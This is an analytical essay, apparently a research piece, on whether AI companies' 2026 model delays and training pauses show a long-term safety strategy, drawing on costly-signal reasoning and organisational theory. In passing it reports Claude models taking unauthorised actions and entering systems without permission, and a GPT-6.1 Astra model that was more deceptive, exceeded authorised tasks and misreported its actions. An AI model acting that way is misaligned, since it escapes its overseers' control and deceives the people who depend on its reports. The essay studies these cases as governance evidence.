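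On 5 November METR, which had seen internal data, published an estimate that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. On 10 November, Anthropic said in its amended listing papers that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones.

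This is the clearest case so far of the rewrite changing what Anthropic had to do. Under version 2.0, a model that could dramatically accelerate AI development would have needed at least Level 3 security. The company also expected to require protection against theft by foreign states and a strong case that the model was not pursuing goals of its own. Without the required safeguards, Anthropic would have had to restrict the model and pause further training, unless it used the exception for rivals.

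Under version 3.4, crossing the threshold brings other duties. Anthropic must pursue ambitious security projects, keep central records of its AI development, assess its models' behaviour systematically and report on all of this. If it cuts important information from a Risk Report, it must let an outside reviewer read the missing parts and publish a verdict. It has to delay its models only if it is clearly ahead or if all its competitors are careful. With Astra competing closely for its customers, Anthropic could hardly claim a clear lead. A company can still stop without a rule requiring it, as OpenAI did in August and Anthropic did for six weeks, but then the decision rests with its managers.

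Anthropic's statement is some evidence for its explanation of the rewrite. If the old policy discouraged the company from admitting that it had crossed a threshold, it should be more willing to do so once the consequences are milder, and in November it was. But there are other explanations. METR had published its estimate five days earlier. Anthropic was also eight days from pricing its shares, when leaving out an important fact could have led to lawsuits. Investors may even have welcomed the admission, since they could read it as a sign that the company's models would soon improve faster.

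The incentive to play down the danger remained even after the consequences became milder. Axios reports that, in August, Anthropic argued that its most capable models did not require a pause if it followed the safeguards in its risk report. METR later reviewed the report and found that it had understated how much AI progress at the company was speeding up. The understatement may not have been deliberate, since the rate of progress is hard to measure and Anthropic had revised its definition of the threshold only a month before, but it made a pause seem less necessary.

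METR could correct the report because Anthropic had given it access to internal data. The public could not check the correction in the same way, because Anthropic withheld most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that releasing it could help other developers move faster. If that is true, competition limits both what a company can safely disclose and how long it can pause. This is a serious weakness because the new policy relies on disclosure to do much of what the pause was supposed to do. Even when outside reviewers find that a company has underestimated a danger, the policy does not oblige it to slow down.

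## Do costly delays show a long-term strategy at work?

Anthropic's policy now rarely requires the company to slow down, and OpenAI's leaves much to its managers' judgment. Yet in 2026 the two companies held back models or paused training at least five times. A company that thought only about the current quarter seems unlikely to do that. Whether the delays are evidence of a longer plan depends on how much the companies lost by them and whether a company without such a plan would have accepted the same losses.

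### When a delay is informative

A costly signal separates two kinds of company that otherwise look alike. Suppose a delay costs c in lost profit. Any company that delays also gets a private benefit b, such as lawsuits avoided, recruits who like careful employers, or computing power it can use for something else. A company that wants AI to be safer also values the safety itself, at v. The delay separates the two kinds of company only if

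b < c < b + v

Suppose, with invented figures, that delaying a launch by a month costs a company $500 million and brings it a private benefit of $200 million, and that a company committed to safety values the extra safety at $400 million. The committed company delays because it counts both benefits, which total $600 million. A company indifferent to safety counts only the $200 million, so it launches on time. If the private benefit were $550 million, both companies would delay, and outsiders would learn nothing about their aims. If instead the cost were $700 million, neither would delay, so launching on time doesn't prove that a company is indifferent to safety.

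The private benefit also depends on how far ahead a company looks. Trust that brings in customers over ten years may be worth more than a month's sales, even to managers who care only about money.

Managers base their decisions on the costs they expect, so an outsider has to estimate those, not the costs the company later incurred. This matters a lot for the two early cases.

### GPT-2 and the first Claude

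In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2 but published only a small version, saying that people might use the full one to mass-produce spam and false news. Larger versions followed in May and August, and the full model came out in November. Nine months is a long delay, but OpenAI had no product to sell and didn't offer paid access to a model until the following year. The announcement also brought OpenAI a lot of attention, and some researchers accused the company of seeking publicity. The episode is reasonable evidence that OpenAI's staff worried about misuse, but hardly any evidence that the company would give up revenue.

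Anthropic's decision not to release Claude in 2022 looks much more expensive. Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner discussed it in *Decoding Intentions* (2023), a Georgetown University study of costly signals in AI. They classed it as an instalment cost, which the sender pays over time, in this case through lost future revenue. In their interpretation, Anthropic accepted the loss to promote restraint in the industry and to avoid the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT's release appeared to cause. Their praise is more credible because Toner was on OpenAI's board at the time, and praising a rival was not in OpenAI's interest.

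Anthropic probably expected to lose much less by waiting than it actually did. It may have given up the position that ChatGPT won, but few people in the summer of 2022 expected a chatbot to become so popular, and OpenAI itself introduced ChatGPT as a research preview. Anthropic was small and would have had to pay for the computing power to serve free users. Waiting also let it see how the public used a rival's chatbot before it offered its own.

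Anthropic opened Claude to customers in March 2023, 104 days after ChatGPT's debut. The timing is consistent with its stated reason for waiting, which was to avoid starting a race, because a rival had already started one. It also means that holding Claude back was a sacrifice only until a rival released its own chatbot.

### The delays of 2026

| What the company delayed | Length | Stated reason | What continued |
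|---|---|---|---|
| General release of Anthropic's Mythos-class models | February to 9 June | Safeguards against hacking weren't ready | Access for selected partners |
| Some of Anthropic's riskier training | Several weeks from late July | Claude had taken unauthorised actions | Other training and all sales |
| Parts of OpenAI's work on Astra | About two weeks for some training in August | The model might have reached the "Critical" level for hacking | Other work on the model |
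| GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved in September; a successor came out in November | It fell short in alignment tests | Sales of GPT-6 Astra |
| Pretraining of Anthropic's next model | At least six weeks from November | Security and alignment needed work | Smaller-scale research and all sales |

In every case the company went on selling its existing models, which kept the cost below that of a real halt.

### Mythos and the shortage of computing power

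*I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports Amodei's account of the first delay, in which Anthropic had its first Mythos-class models in February but made them generally available only in June, once it had stronger safeguards against misuse for hacking. Anthropic's system card of 7 April described Mythos Preview as a "striking leap" over the company's previous best model (Anthropic, 2026). According to Fortune (2026), the company at first considered such models too dangerous to release because they were so good at finding security weaknesses, and instead gave cybersecurity professionals access through Project Glasswing.

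Four months somewhat overstates the delay, because any new model needs some weeks of testing before release. The clearest part of the delay is the 63 days between the announcement on 7 April and the general release on 9 June. Amodei says Anthropic "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". If the lead was four months, those 63 days used up about half of it.

Anthropic recovered some of this from its partners. The model catalogue LLM Reference lists about 12 launch partners and more than 40 other organisations, and gives their price as $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, two and a half times what the public later paid. According to the product page for Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the programme later grew by about 150 organisations in more than fifteen countries. Anthropic could also use the model for its own research while its rivals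 could not study it.

Some sceptics suspected that Anthropic simply lacked the computing power to serve everyone. Lee (2026), in *Anthropic's Capacity Pinch Cracks the Door for OpenAI*, reports that the accusation intensified as Anthropic's service became less reliable and outside analysts questioned how big an advance Mythos was. Anthropic says its motive was purely safety. A company short of capacity would be expected to charge a few customers a high price, but so would a company with a unique product.

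The form of the June release suggests that a chip shortage doesn't fully explain the delay. Anthropic gave the public Fable 5, a version with strict safeguards, and kept Mythos 5 for vetted partners. If it had only been waiting for more chips, it would have had no need to separate the two. But a shortage could still make the delay weaker evidence of a long-term strategy, even if it wasn't the reason for the delay. If Anthropic couldn't have served the public properly in April, waiting cost it less than Amodei suggests. Figures for its spare capacity in April and June would help to settle this.

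Legal liability and reputation are harder to dismiss. If criminals had used Mythos to break into company networks, many of Anthropic's business customers would have been among the victims. Even a purely commercial firm planning a few years ahead would have seen the danger. Anthropic also feared theft. Gizmodo reports that from early April Anthropic moved many employees, including around 150 product engineers, to work on security, reliability and privacy, partly because Mythos was valuable enough to attract well-resourced attackers. Taking engineers off products was expensive, but Anthropic would have lost its lead if the model had been stolen.

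Waiting to learn from a rival's experience doesn't fit, because Anthropic believed it was months ahead and had nobody to learn from.

Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* asks why Anthropic released Fable if Mythos was so dangerous, and points to an economic motive. The safeguards are a partial answer, because a model's danger depends on what it will do for members of the public. Fortune notes that the release came just over a week after Anthropic confidentially filed its listing papers. But the listing was still five months away, so this is only weak evidence that investors were the reason the delay ended.

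### Requests from the government

A company may also wait because the government asks it to. In June the Trump administration asked OpenAI to give GPT-5.6 to a short list of trusted partners first, according to *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026). The request came out of talks with the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director and Office of Science and Technology Policy. Altman told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer during this preview period".

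To outsiders, the GPT-5.6 preview would have looked much like Project Glasswing. But OpenAI's acceptance of the government's request is evidence only that it was willing to cooperate, because a company with no interest in safety would also hesitate to refuse. Such a request is a short-term pressure to delay, so an explanation based on short-term incentives doesn't always predict a quick release.

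Stan describes the request as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company in advance to restrict a launch. If that's right, no similar request led Anthropic to restrict Mythos in April, though the government may have given informal advice. Mowshowitz thinks legitimate considerations, some not obvious to the public, forced Anthropic to make several of the decisions for which Amodei claims credit, but he doesn't name those considerations.

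The government later had more direct control over Mythos. According to notices on Anthropic's product page, Mythos 5 became unavailable, the company restored access for a set of American organisations after the government approved, and export controls on the model have since ended. Anthropic did not choose these interruptions, so they should not be counted as sacrifices it made.

Stratechery considers Anthropic's actions understandable, but also asks why the company fought a government that was doing what it claimed to want. Anthropic may favour restrictions that apply to everyone but oppose those that apply only to its own product, though lost sales would explain its resistance just as well.

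Axios reports that by August both companies also faced a voluntary federal review of new models, and that the details of the review were unpublished. Outsiders therefore can't rule out that officials influenced the date of Astra's September release.

### Two pauses in the summer

When OpenAI paused parts of its work on Astra in August, Altman wrote that the company had always said it would act if it felt that "model capabilities were outstripping the pace of safety and alignment". He was appealing to an earlier plan, although OpenAI was rewriting its safety framework at the time.

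OpenAI also had a more immediate reason to pause, which was to keep its researchers. Axios lists four recent departures from the company, including its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, and its head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, considered the pause a legitimate effort to avoid releasing misaligned models, but also argued that more researchers would have left without it. Losing them would have hurt OpenAI commercially, so part of the cost of pausing was a cost of retaining staff.

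The pause turned out to do OpenAI little commercial harm. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, and within about two weeks it had overtaken Claude Fable in the business spending that Ramp tracks. OpenAI couldn't have known this in August, when it was behind Anthropic with business customers and expected to list its shares. It probably expected to lose more from the pause than it did, the reverse of what happened with Claude in 2022.

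Toner, by then a former OpenAI board member, welcomed the pause. She argued that pacing AI development means companies giving themselves enough time to meet a reasonable safety standard, not delaying for a fixed period. By that measure, the length of the pause matters less than what the company had to achieve before resuming, and OpenAI made that harder to judge by rewriting its framework.

Anthropic, meanwhile, had already paused some work when it was arguing that its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that, after disclosing three incidents in July, Anthropic stopped outside hacking tests on unreleased models and briefly stopped its own. For several weeks, it also suspended the riskier kinds of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic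 pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, notes that Claude Mythos 5 was responsible for one of the incidents.

Anthropic said nothing publicly about the pause until the start of September. Reputation is therefore an unlikely motive, since a secret pause can't attract customers or calm critics while it lasts. Liability is still a possible motive, because Claude had gained access to systems it had no permission to enter. The pause was probably sincere, but almost any company would suspend a test in which this had happened until it understood what had gone wrong.

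### Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model fell short of its standards in alignment tests. According to the Wall Street Journal, the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks users had authorised.

In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, the complexity scientist Andrea Baronchelli supports OpenAI's decision, comparing it to a carmaker's refusal to sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail. But the comparison also shows why the decision is weak evidence of a long-term strategy. Carmakers fix brakes because faulty ones are bad for business. Similarly, few companies would want to pay for an AI agent with access to their files and accounts if it exceeds its instructions and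 then misreports what it did.

Still, the decision not to release GPT-6.1 was costly. OpenAI had already spent money on the model and set a release month, and Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5.5, which it called the new leading model, only six days before the report. A company that cared most about matching its rivals' launches might have released GPT-6.1 with a warning. But OpenAI lost only an upgrade, because it kept selling its flagship, GPT-6 Astra, and released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

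In the same collection, Fazl Barez, who leads an AI governance initiative at Oxford, welcomed the decision but objected that such choices shouldn't depend only on a company's voluntary process. Outsiders can't judge how high OpenAI set its standard. The company was strict if GPT-6.1 narrowly failed, but if the model failed badly, no business would have wanted it.

### Amodei's nine decisions

A draft federal bill that Anthropic had shared with Congress leaked in October. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI wrote on 19 October that the company's response to the criticism was "still not really engaging with the heart" of the matter. His nine complaints also included Anthropic's in-house chip team, its dropped promise to pause, and the fact that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI development tasks. He also cited a letter to Congress that blamed Claude's hacking on a misconfiguration. The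 company later walked the letter back.

Amodei replied two days later by listing nine decisions that he said had made AI safer at a commercial cost. He acknowledged that people could suggest an ulterior motive for each. The first column of the table below follows Mowshowitz's summary of the decisions, and the second gives the most plausible ulterior motive.

| Decision | A commercial reason for it |
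|---|---|
| Supporting SB 53 and other state laws | Rivals have to follow the same rules |
| Very strict filters against biological misuse | Less risk of lawsuits and scandal |
| Holding back Mythos | Limited computing power; anxious business customers |
| Publishing *Policy on the AI Exponential* | Influence over future laws |
| The clash with the US Department of War | Appeal to staff and customers who dislike military work |
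| Supporting export controls | Slower Chinese competitors |
| Refusing to sell to companies based in China | Less chance that rivals copy its models |
| Publishing long safety reports | Trust from business customers |
| Giving 5 per cent of its stock to a public benefit fund | Goodwill before the share listing |

A decision may have a commercial reason that is too small to explain it. Mowshowitz accepts that the decisions were costly and doesn't regard any of them as a nefarious scheme. At the offer price of $83 a share, the gift of stock would be worth about $55 billion, which seems a lot to pay for goodwill. But the gift is poor evidence about release dates, because it doesn't delay a model.

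The biological filters are better evidence. Constantin reports that biologists joke about how strict the filters are and that rivals sometimes use them as a selling point against Anthropic. The company therefore keeps losing sales, and could stop this at any time by loosening the filters. Its strategy of leading by example also requires it to keep precautions like this even when rivals benefit. The evidence would be stronger if Anthropic published how many customers it had lost because of the filters.

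Amodei regards the first four items on Calvin's list, which concern chips, computing power and automated research, as ordinary business that predates his call to slow down. He concedes that Anthropic could have done better with the letter, the draft bill and a remark that "you can't do safety from second place". His own list doesn't really address the complaints about speed. Of the nine decisions, only the one on Mythos clearly kept a finished model from the public, and it didn't stop Anthropic from building the next one.

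### Six weeks in November

The delay that Amodei announced on 30 November did affect the next model. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reports that Anthropic moved the start of pretraining, the long first stage of training, from November to January. Some coverage mistook this for a delayed launch. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, wrote that the company was delaying a model's public release by six weeks.

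Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, points out that customers kept every current model, including Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic had released on 9 November. The delay will therefore cost the company revenue only if it makes the next model come out later. Smaller-scale research also continued, and Amodei expects it to make up "some (but far from all)" of the lost time.

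Amodei calls six weeks very substantial because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks would be half of a three-month lead. But Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that his group, the AI Futures Project, estimates the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though it thinks this is slightly too low. Anthropic's 14-day wait before using new models in research would have a larger effect, about two to four weeks, if the company kept to it throughout the period when AI speeds up its own development.

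Both estimates can be right. A late pretraining run may delay a product by weeks while researchers keep finding better methods, which the eventual run can use. In that case Anthropic would have made a real commercial sacrifice that hardly slowed the arrival of dangerous AI.

The delay may also have cost Anthropic very little. A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) suggested that the company might have just finished pretraining other models and needed its computers for the later stages of training anyway. Another replied that an insider would probably expose such a trick. The original training schedule would show whether Anthropic had booked the computing power for November and how it used that power instead.

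The reassignment of staff is harder to explain as a natural part of the cycle. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security and monitoring, and was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders. They came from the teams that build its models. Losing experienced people slows research regardless of when the next training run starts. However, part of their new work protects Anthropic's own property, as the security work on Mythos did.

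Investors did not seem to mind the delay. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent that day to $106.45. 정 (2026), in the Korean market report *AI 개발속도 늦춰도 앤트로픽 16% 급등⋯뉴욕증시 동반 상승*, puts the gain in the company's value at $190 billion, but also mentions other likely causes. Bargain hunters were buying after the price had fallen below the offer price the week before, and technology shares were rising generally, with Google's parent company up 7.4 per cent. One day's trading therefore can't show that investors liked the delay. But if managers had expected this reaction, they would have had little reason to think of the delay as a sacrifice.

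Amodei denied that any incident, or credible concern about one, had caused the decision. Nolan describes other pressures on Anthropic: a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had just declared that it was not a safe AI lab, several prominent safety researchers had broken with the company, and more than 100 people had protested outside its offices on the day of the listing. A delay that answered these critics would have helped Anthropic keep employees who agreed with them.

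The timing also fits a short-term explanation, that Anthropic hurried to impress investors and relaxed afterwards. It released Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 while it was preparing to sell shares, and announced the delay eleven days after trading began.

On the other side, Amodei's September essay had given the reason before the decision, and the delay went further than anything Anthropic had committed to there. Johnson quotes another passage from the November essay that may be stronger evidence than the six-week delay. Anthropic had limited its own employees' use of a frontier model while it continued testing and improved its monitoring. A company that keeps a model from customers can still use it for research, but it gives up that advantage too if it keeps the model from staff. Amodei didn't name the model or say how long the limits lasted, so outsiders can't work out how much Anthropic gave up.

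### Did the delays last when a rival moved ahead?

The longest delays came when the company was ahead or believed it was. A leader that waits gives up some of the profit it could make before others catch up, but its customers have no better product to switch to. A company that has fallen behind can lose its customers, and possibly its investors, so a delay then is better evidence that it puts something else ahead of profit.

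- Claude in 2022: the delay didn't last. Anthropic released the model a few months after ChatGPT, as its reason for waiting implied it would.
- Mythos: nobody overtook Anthropic before June. The company's willingness to wait behind a rival was never tested.
- Astra in August: OpenAI paused while Anthropic was ahead in selling to businesses, but resumed within weeks and launched two days after Fable 5.1, for reasons that remain unclear.
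- GPT-6.1 Astra: the delay lasted. OpenAI withdrew the model after Anthropic had claimed the lead, and never released it.

The GPT-6.1 delay is therefore the hardest case to explain if rivals' launches override everything else. It is weak evidence of a long-term strategy, though, since an unreliable agent would also have lost sales within weeks. The Mythos delay is stronger evidence of such a strategy, because Anthropic gave up a profitable lead to avoid a danger that would mostly have fallen on others. But it is less of a problem for the view that rivals' launches override everything else, because waiting was relatively safe.

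Together, the delays rule out the simplest short-term explanation, that companies release whatever they have as soon as they can. They are consistent with a better one, that lawsuits, resignations, officials and nervous customers also put pressure on companies over weeks or months, and that this sometimes outweighs the pressure from a rival's launch. Most of the 2026 delays followed an incident, a bad test result or a wave of criticism, as we would expect if this explanation were right. The clearest exception is the six-week delay, if Amodei is right that nothing in particular prompted it.

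Amodei has said that Anthropic will extend that delay if it isn't satisfied with its safety and security work by January. If OpenAI were clearly ahead by then, an extension would be a far bigger sacrifice than any Anthropic made in 2026, and it would be hard to explain by short-term interest. If pretraining starts on time, the evaluators now working inside the company may be the only outsiders who can judge whether the safety and security work was finished.

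## What happens inside a company between strategy and decision?

Short-term and long-term explanations both treat a company as a single person who weighs pressures against a plan. But a decision about a release or a budget usually passes through several teams and executives, who may want different things. Researchers who study organisations have described how routines and bargaining can produce a result that follows neither the pressures nor the plan.

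The political scientist Graham Allison made this argument about governments. Allison (1969), in *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, explained the American naval blockade of Cuba in October 1962 in three ways:

- Model I, rational policy, treats the government as one actor with one set of goals. The analyst looks for an aim that would make the action the best choice. On this account the United States chose a blockade because it was a middle course between doing nothing and attacking.
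- Model II, organisational process, treats the action as the output of large organisations that follow routines. For example, ten days passed between the decision to send a spy plane over western Cuba and the flight that found the missiles, partly because the Air Force and the CIA were arguing over whose pilots should fly it.
- Model III, bureaucratic politics, treats the action as the result of bargaining among people with different jobs, interests and amounts of power. Their views depend heavily on their positions, and the outcome may be something that none of them intended.

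Most explanations of AI companies' decisions, whether they cite short-term incentives or long-term strategy, are versions of Model I. Allison noticed that when a government did something Model I had not predicted, analysts often called it a mistake. When an AI company does so, critics are more likely to call it hypocrisy. An analyst using Models II and III would first find out who controlled the decision and what procedure they followed.

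### A fifth of OpenAI's computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment to find ways to control AI systems smarter than all humans combined. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the company's chief scientist, led it with the researcher Jan Leike. OpenAI promised the work "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Ten months later both leaders resigned and OpenAI disbanded the team, which had about 25 members left.

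Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, spoke to half a dozen people familiar with the team, who all said it had never received anything close to 20 per cent. One of them said OpenAI had never made clear how to calculate the figure. The possible meanings differ enormously. If the computing power secured by July 2023 is 100 units, the team should have received:

| Meaning of the promise | Units over four years | Units in the first ten months |
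|---|---|---|
| 20 per cent every year | 80 | About 17 |
| 5 per cent every year | 20 | About 4 |
| 1 per cent a year for three years, then the rest | 20 | Less than 1 |

OpenAI promised the team 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by July 2023. If that meant 20 per cent every year, OpenAI broke the promise. If it meant to provide most of the computing power in the fourth year, a team that had received 1 per cent was still on schedule when the company disbanded it. If the company's total computing power later grew fourfold, the promised amount would be only 5 per cent of the new total.

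Model II gave reason to expect that OpenAI would have trouble keeping its promise. Allison writes that organisations usually set a budget by making small adjustments to last year's, so one should be cautious about predicting a large shift between units in a single year. OpenAI reviewed its computing budget every quarter, and the Superalignment team got its share through that process. Teams could request extra capacity between reviews, but managers routinely rejected this team's requests. To keep the promise, somebody would have had to set the computing power aside before the usual bargaining began, and none of Kahn's sources describes anyone doing so.

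The sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan offer a different mechanism in *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977). They argue that organisations adopt some structures because outsiders expect them, and that these structures bring legitimacy and make it easier to raise money. Their examples include safety departments, which organisations value whether or not they measurably contribute to output. Running daily work strictly by such structures would often be inefficient, so organisations keep a gap between formal policy and daily work, a practice called decoupling. They leave goals vague, avoid measuring results and turn inspection into a ceremony. Hospitals, for instance, treat patients but try to ignore information on cure rates.

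A promise of a fifth of the computing power, with no agreed way to measure it, fits this description well. The revised safety frameworks may be another case, if the reports they require turn out not to affect what companies build. Meyer and Rowan think decoupling works through people's confidence and good faith, so it doesn't require anyone to lie. The people who announced the promise may have believed it, and the team did real research, including a December 2023 paper on using a weaker model to control a stronger one.

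Bargaining could also explain the shortage. Five of Kahn's sources said it had worsened after November 2023, when Sutskever took part in the failed attempt to remove Altman. Without him, nobody on the team had enough influence to argue successfully for its computing power. Another source said the problems had existed from the beginning, which would suggest routines or decoupling instead. Both accounts may be right if the team started with too little computing power and then lost its best advocate.

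A Model I explanation is still possible, because OpenAI's leaders may have wanted the chips for something else. Senior people knew about the refusals, since Kahn reports that Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, told the team about them and that Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was involved in the decisions. After Leike resigned, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that they wanted close testing of models in development, so they may have come to doubt the team's more theoretical approach. In *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, Holmes thought that moving the researchers into the company's wider research arm might be sensible, but that critics had good reason to doubt the new structure would give safety enough priority.

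Competition for customers helps explain why chips were scarce, and OpenAI's mission helps explain why it made the promise. Neither explains why the company publicly promised a precise percentage and then left its own staff unsure what it meant. Routines and decoupling explain that better.

### The November 2023 board crisis

Sutskever lost his influence in a dispute about Altman rather than about computing budgets. Farrow and Marantz report in *Sam Altman May Control Our Future* (2026) that in the autumn of 2023 he sent secret memos to three other members of OpenAI's board. For weeks they had been privately discussing whether Altman and Brockman were fit to run the company.

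More detail came out in Musk v. OpenAI, the lawsuit in which Elon Musk, another co-founder, accused OpenAI's leaders of abandoning its charitable purpose. In a deposition in October 2025, Sutskever testified that for at least a year he had considered proposing Altman's removal, and that he had been waiting until most of the board was not obviously friendly with Altman. He had also written a 52-page memo accusing Altman of lying to executives and setting them against one another, and he said that much of its evidence had come from Murati.

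A long-term explanation can account for the dismissal, since the non-profit board existed to protect the mission. Employees were about to sell shares and most of them threatened to leave, so a short-term explanation can account for the reversal. Model III accounts for both and also helps explain the timing. If Sutskever's testimony is accurate, the proposal came when the votes were available, not when he first became worried.

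Nobody seems to have intended the result. The directors wanted a new chief executive, but within five days they had the old one back, and several of them left the board. Sutskever, who had told Altman he was fired, publicly regretted his part and never returned to work at OpenAI. Most of Kahn's sources said Sutskever's team then found it even harder to get computing power. A researcher who looked only for rivals' launches or changes of strategy in early 2024 would miss this cause.

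OpenAI's directors also distrusted Altman over the approval of releases. *The Optimist* (2025), a biography of Altman by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey, describes three incidents. OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint safety board that was supposed to review new models. Altman told OpenAI's directors that it had approved three controversial additions to GPT-4, but Helen Toner asked for the documents and found that it had approved only one. Microsoft also tested GPT-4 in India before the safety board had approved the test, and OpenAI's directors learned of this from an employee. Later, Altman told Murati that the legal department had said GPT-4 Turbo didn't need a review. When she checked, the company's top lawyer said he had not told Altman that.

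These disputes may have had different causes. The test in India could have happened because two companies with separate procedures each assumed the other had handled the approval. The disagreement over GPT-4 Turbo looks more like a struggle between executives over who could waive a check. Both cases involved a formal procedure, and an outsider who knew only that it existed would have overestimated how much it controlled. But much of this evidence appears to come from people who had fallen out with Altman, so it needs the same caution as other insider accounts.

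The lawsuit also produced private notes that Brockman wrote in 2017, which the court unsealed in January 2026. In them, he considered turning OpenAI into a for-profit company and wondered what would make him a billion dollars. He also worried that telling Musk the founders were committed to the non-profit would prove to have been a lie if they converted it a few months later. OpenAI said Musk's lawyers had quoted the notes selectively. The notes show that commercial and charitable aims were competing in one founder's mind two years before OpenAI added its profit-making arm, though they don't show what the company as a whole wanted.

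Goldman (2026), in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, reports that after three weeks of testimony the jury took two hours to find, on 18 May 2026, that Musk had missed the three-year deadline for his claims. The jury's role was advisory, but OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) notes that the judge accepted its finding. Musk vowed to appeal, according to PBS. The verdict did not settle whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission, so the testimony and documents are more useful than the verdict for studying the company's motives.

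### Strategies that nobody planned

Long-term strategy can explain a decision only if the plan came before it, but companies sometimes discover their strategy by looking back at what they have done. *Of strategies, deliberate and emergent* (Mintzberg and Waters, 1985) places real strategies on a continuum from deliberate to emergent. A deliberate strategy is one that people intend in advance and then carry out. An emergent strategy is a pattern that nobody intended as a whole but that is consistent across many separate decisions.

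OpenAI's policy of gradual release seems to have emerged largely from practice rather than from a plan. By Altman's account, the company discovered the policy through the staged release of GPT-2, which it had decided on for a different reason, the fear of misuse.

Neither pressure from customers nor the doctrine can explain that release, because neither existed yet. But the doctrine could have influenced later releases, such as the staged launch of GPT-6 Astra in 2026. An emergent strategy can become deliberate once managers recognise the pattern and start to follow it. A researcher therefore has to find out when that happened before using the strategy to explain a decision.

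Mintzberg and Waters also describe an "umbrella" strategy, in which leaders set broad limits and others decide what to do within them. This probably fits most developers' release policies better than a detailed plan does. A chief executive might insist on frequent releases, for example, while product managers choose the dates and safety staff choose the tests. The company would then have a real long-term strategy, but it would not explain why a particular model came out when it did and not three weeks later.

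### How accepted risk grows

Pressure can also change what people regard as safe, so that they never have to choose between safety and the schedule. The sociologist Diane Vaughan reached this conclusion about the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch in January 1986. Rubber-like seals called O-rings had failed, letting hot gas escape through a joint in one of its booster rockets. By contrast, the official investigation suggested that NASA managers had knowingly taken a risk and broken rules to keep to the schedule.

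In *Theorizing disaster*, Vaughan (2004) recounts how she came to reject that explanation while working on her 1996 book, *The Challenger Launch Decision*. She had chosen the case as an example of misconduct. More than a year into the project, she checked three of the most controversial supposed violations against NASA's procedures and found that all three actions had followed the rules. For instance, the investigators had thought a manager who "waived" a launch constraint was ignoring it. But at NASA, a waiver was a signed document that allowed an exception after an extra engineering review.

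Vaughan then reconstructed the decisions about the boosters from 1977 to 1985, using the National Archives' collection of more than 122,000 pages of NASA documents, transcripts of 160 interviews by government investigators, and interviews of her own. She found a repeated sequence:

1. Engineers found damage to the O-rings after a flight and treated it as a sign of possible danger.
2. They analysed the damage and concluded that the risk was acceptable.
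3. The shuttle flew again and returned safely.
4. The successful flight became a precedent for accepting similar damage, and over time they accepted more of it.

Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. Schedule and cost pressures mattered mainly because engineers and managers had come to see them as normal. The organisation's structure also hid how serious the problem was. Engineers argued for whole days over thick packets of charts at the lowest level of review, but the top-level review spent ten minutes on two pages. On the night before the launch, engineers objected because of the cold, and managers overruled them. But the same engineers had helped produce the earlier assessments that made flying with damaged seals seem acceptable.

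Inconclusive safety tests may be a similar case in AI. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI released Astra even though Apollo Research had not reached a firm conclusion about either model. No law required a firm verdict from Apollo before release. If each launch without an obvious disaster makes the next inconclusive result easier to accept, the companies' standards could fall without anyone breaking a rule or deciding to lower them.

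This would explain how people who care about safety can sincerely approve a release that they might have opposed two years earlier, which the usual accounts of pressure leave out. But two releases by different companies don't establish a trend. To show one, a researcher would have to compare what staff at the same company wrote about inconclusive tests over several years, as Vaughan did with O-ring damage.

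Most of the delays of 2026 followed an incident, a bad test result or a wave of criticism, which shows that companies have not come to treat every warning as normal. This is compatible with Vaughan's account, in which people overlooked signals that were weak, mixed or frequent. It also fits Allison's Model II, in which organisations usually change slowly but may change a great deal after a dramatic failure. Minor problems that appear in every safety report may therefore be more dangerous than a shocking one that appears once.

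### Safety staff and what they can do

Interview studies suggest that staff responsible for ethics often have formal duties but little power. For *Where Responsible AI Meets Reality*, Rakova and colleagues (2021) interviewed 26 practitioners from 19 organisations and found that much of the work was reactive, with companies acting after outside pressure such as bad press. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) interviewed about two dozen technology workers trying to bring ethics into product development. They found that policies, practices and results were decoupled, and identified three obstacles: product launches took priority, ethics was hard to express in the metrics that companies reward, and frequent reorganisations broke up the relationships these workers relied on.

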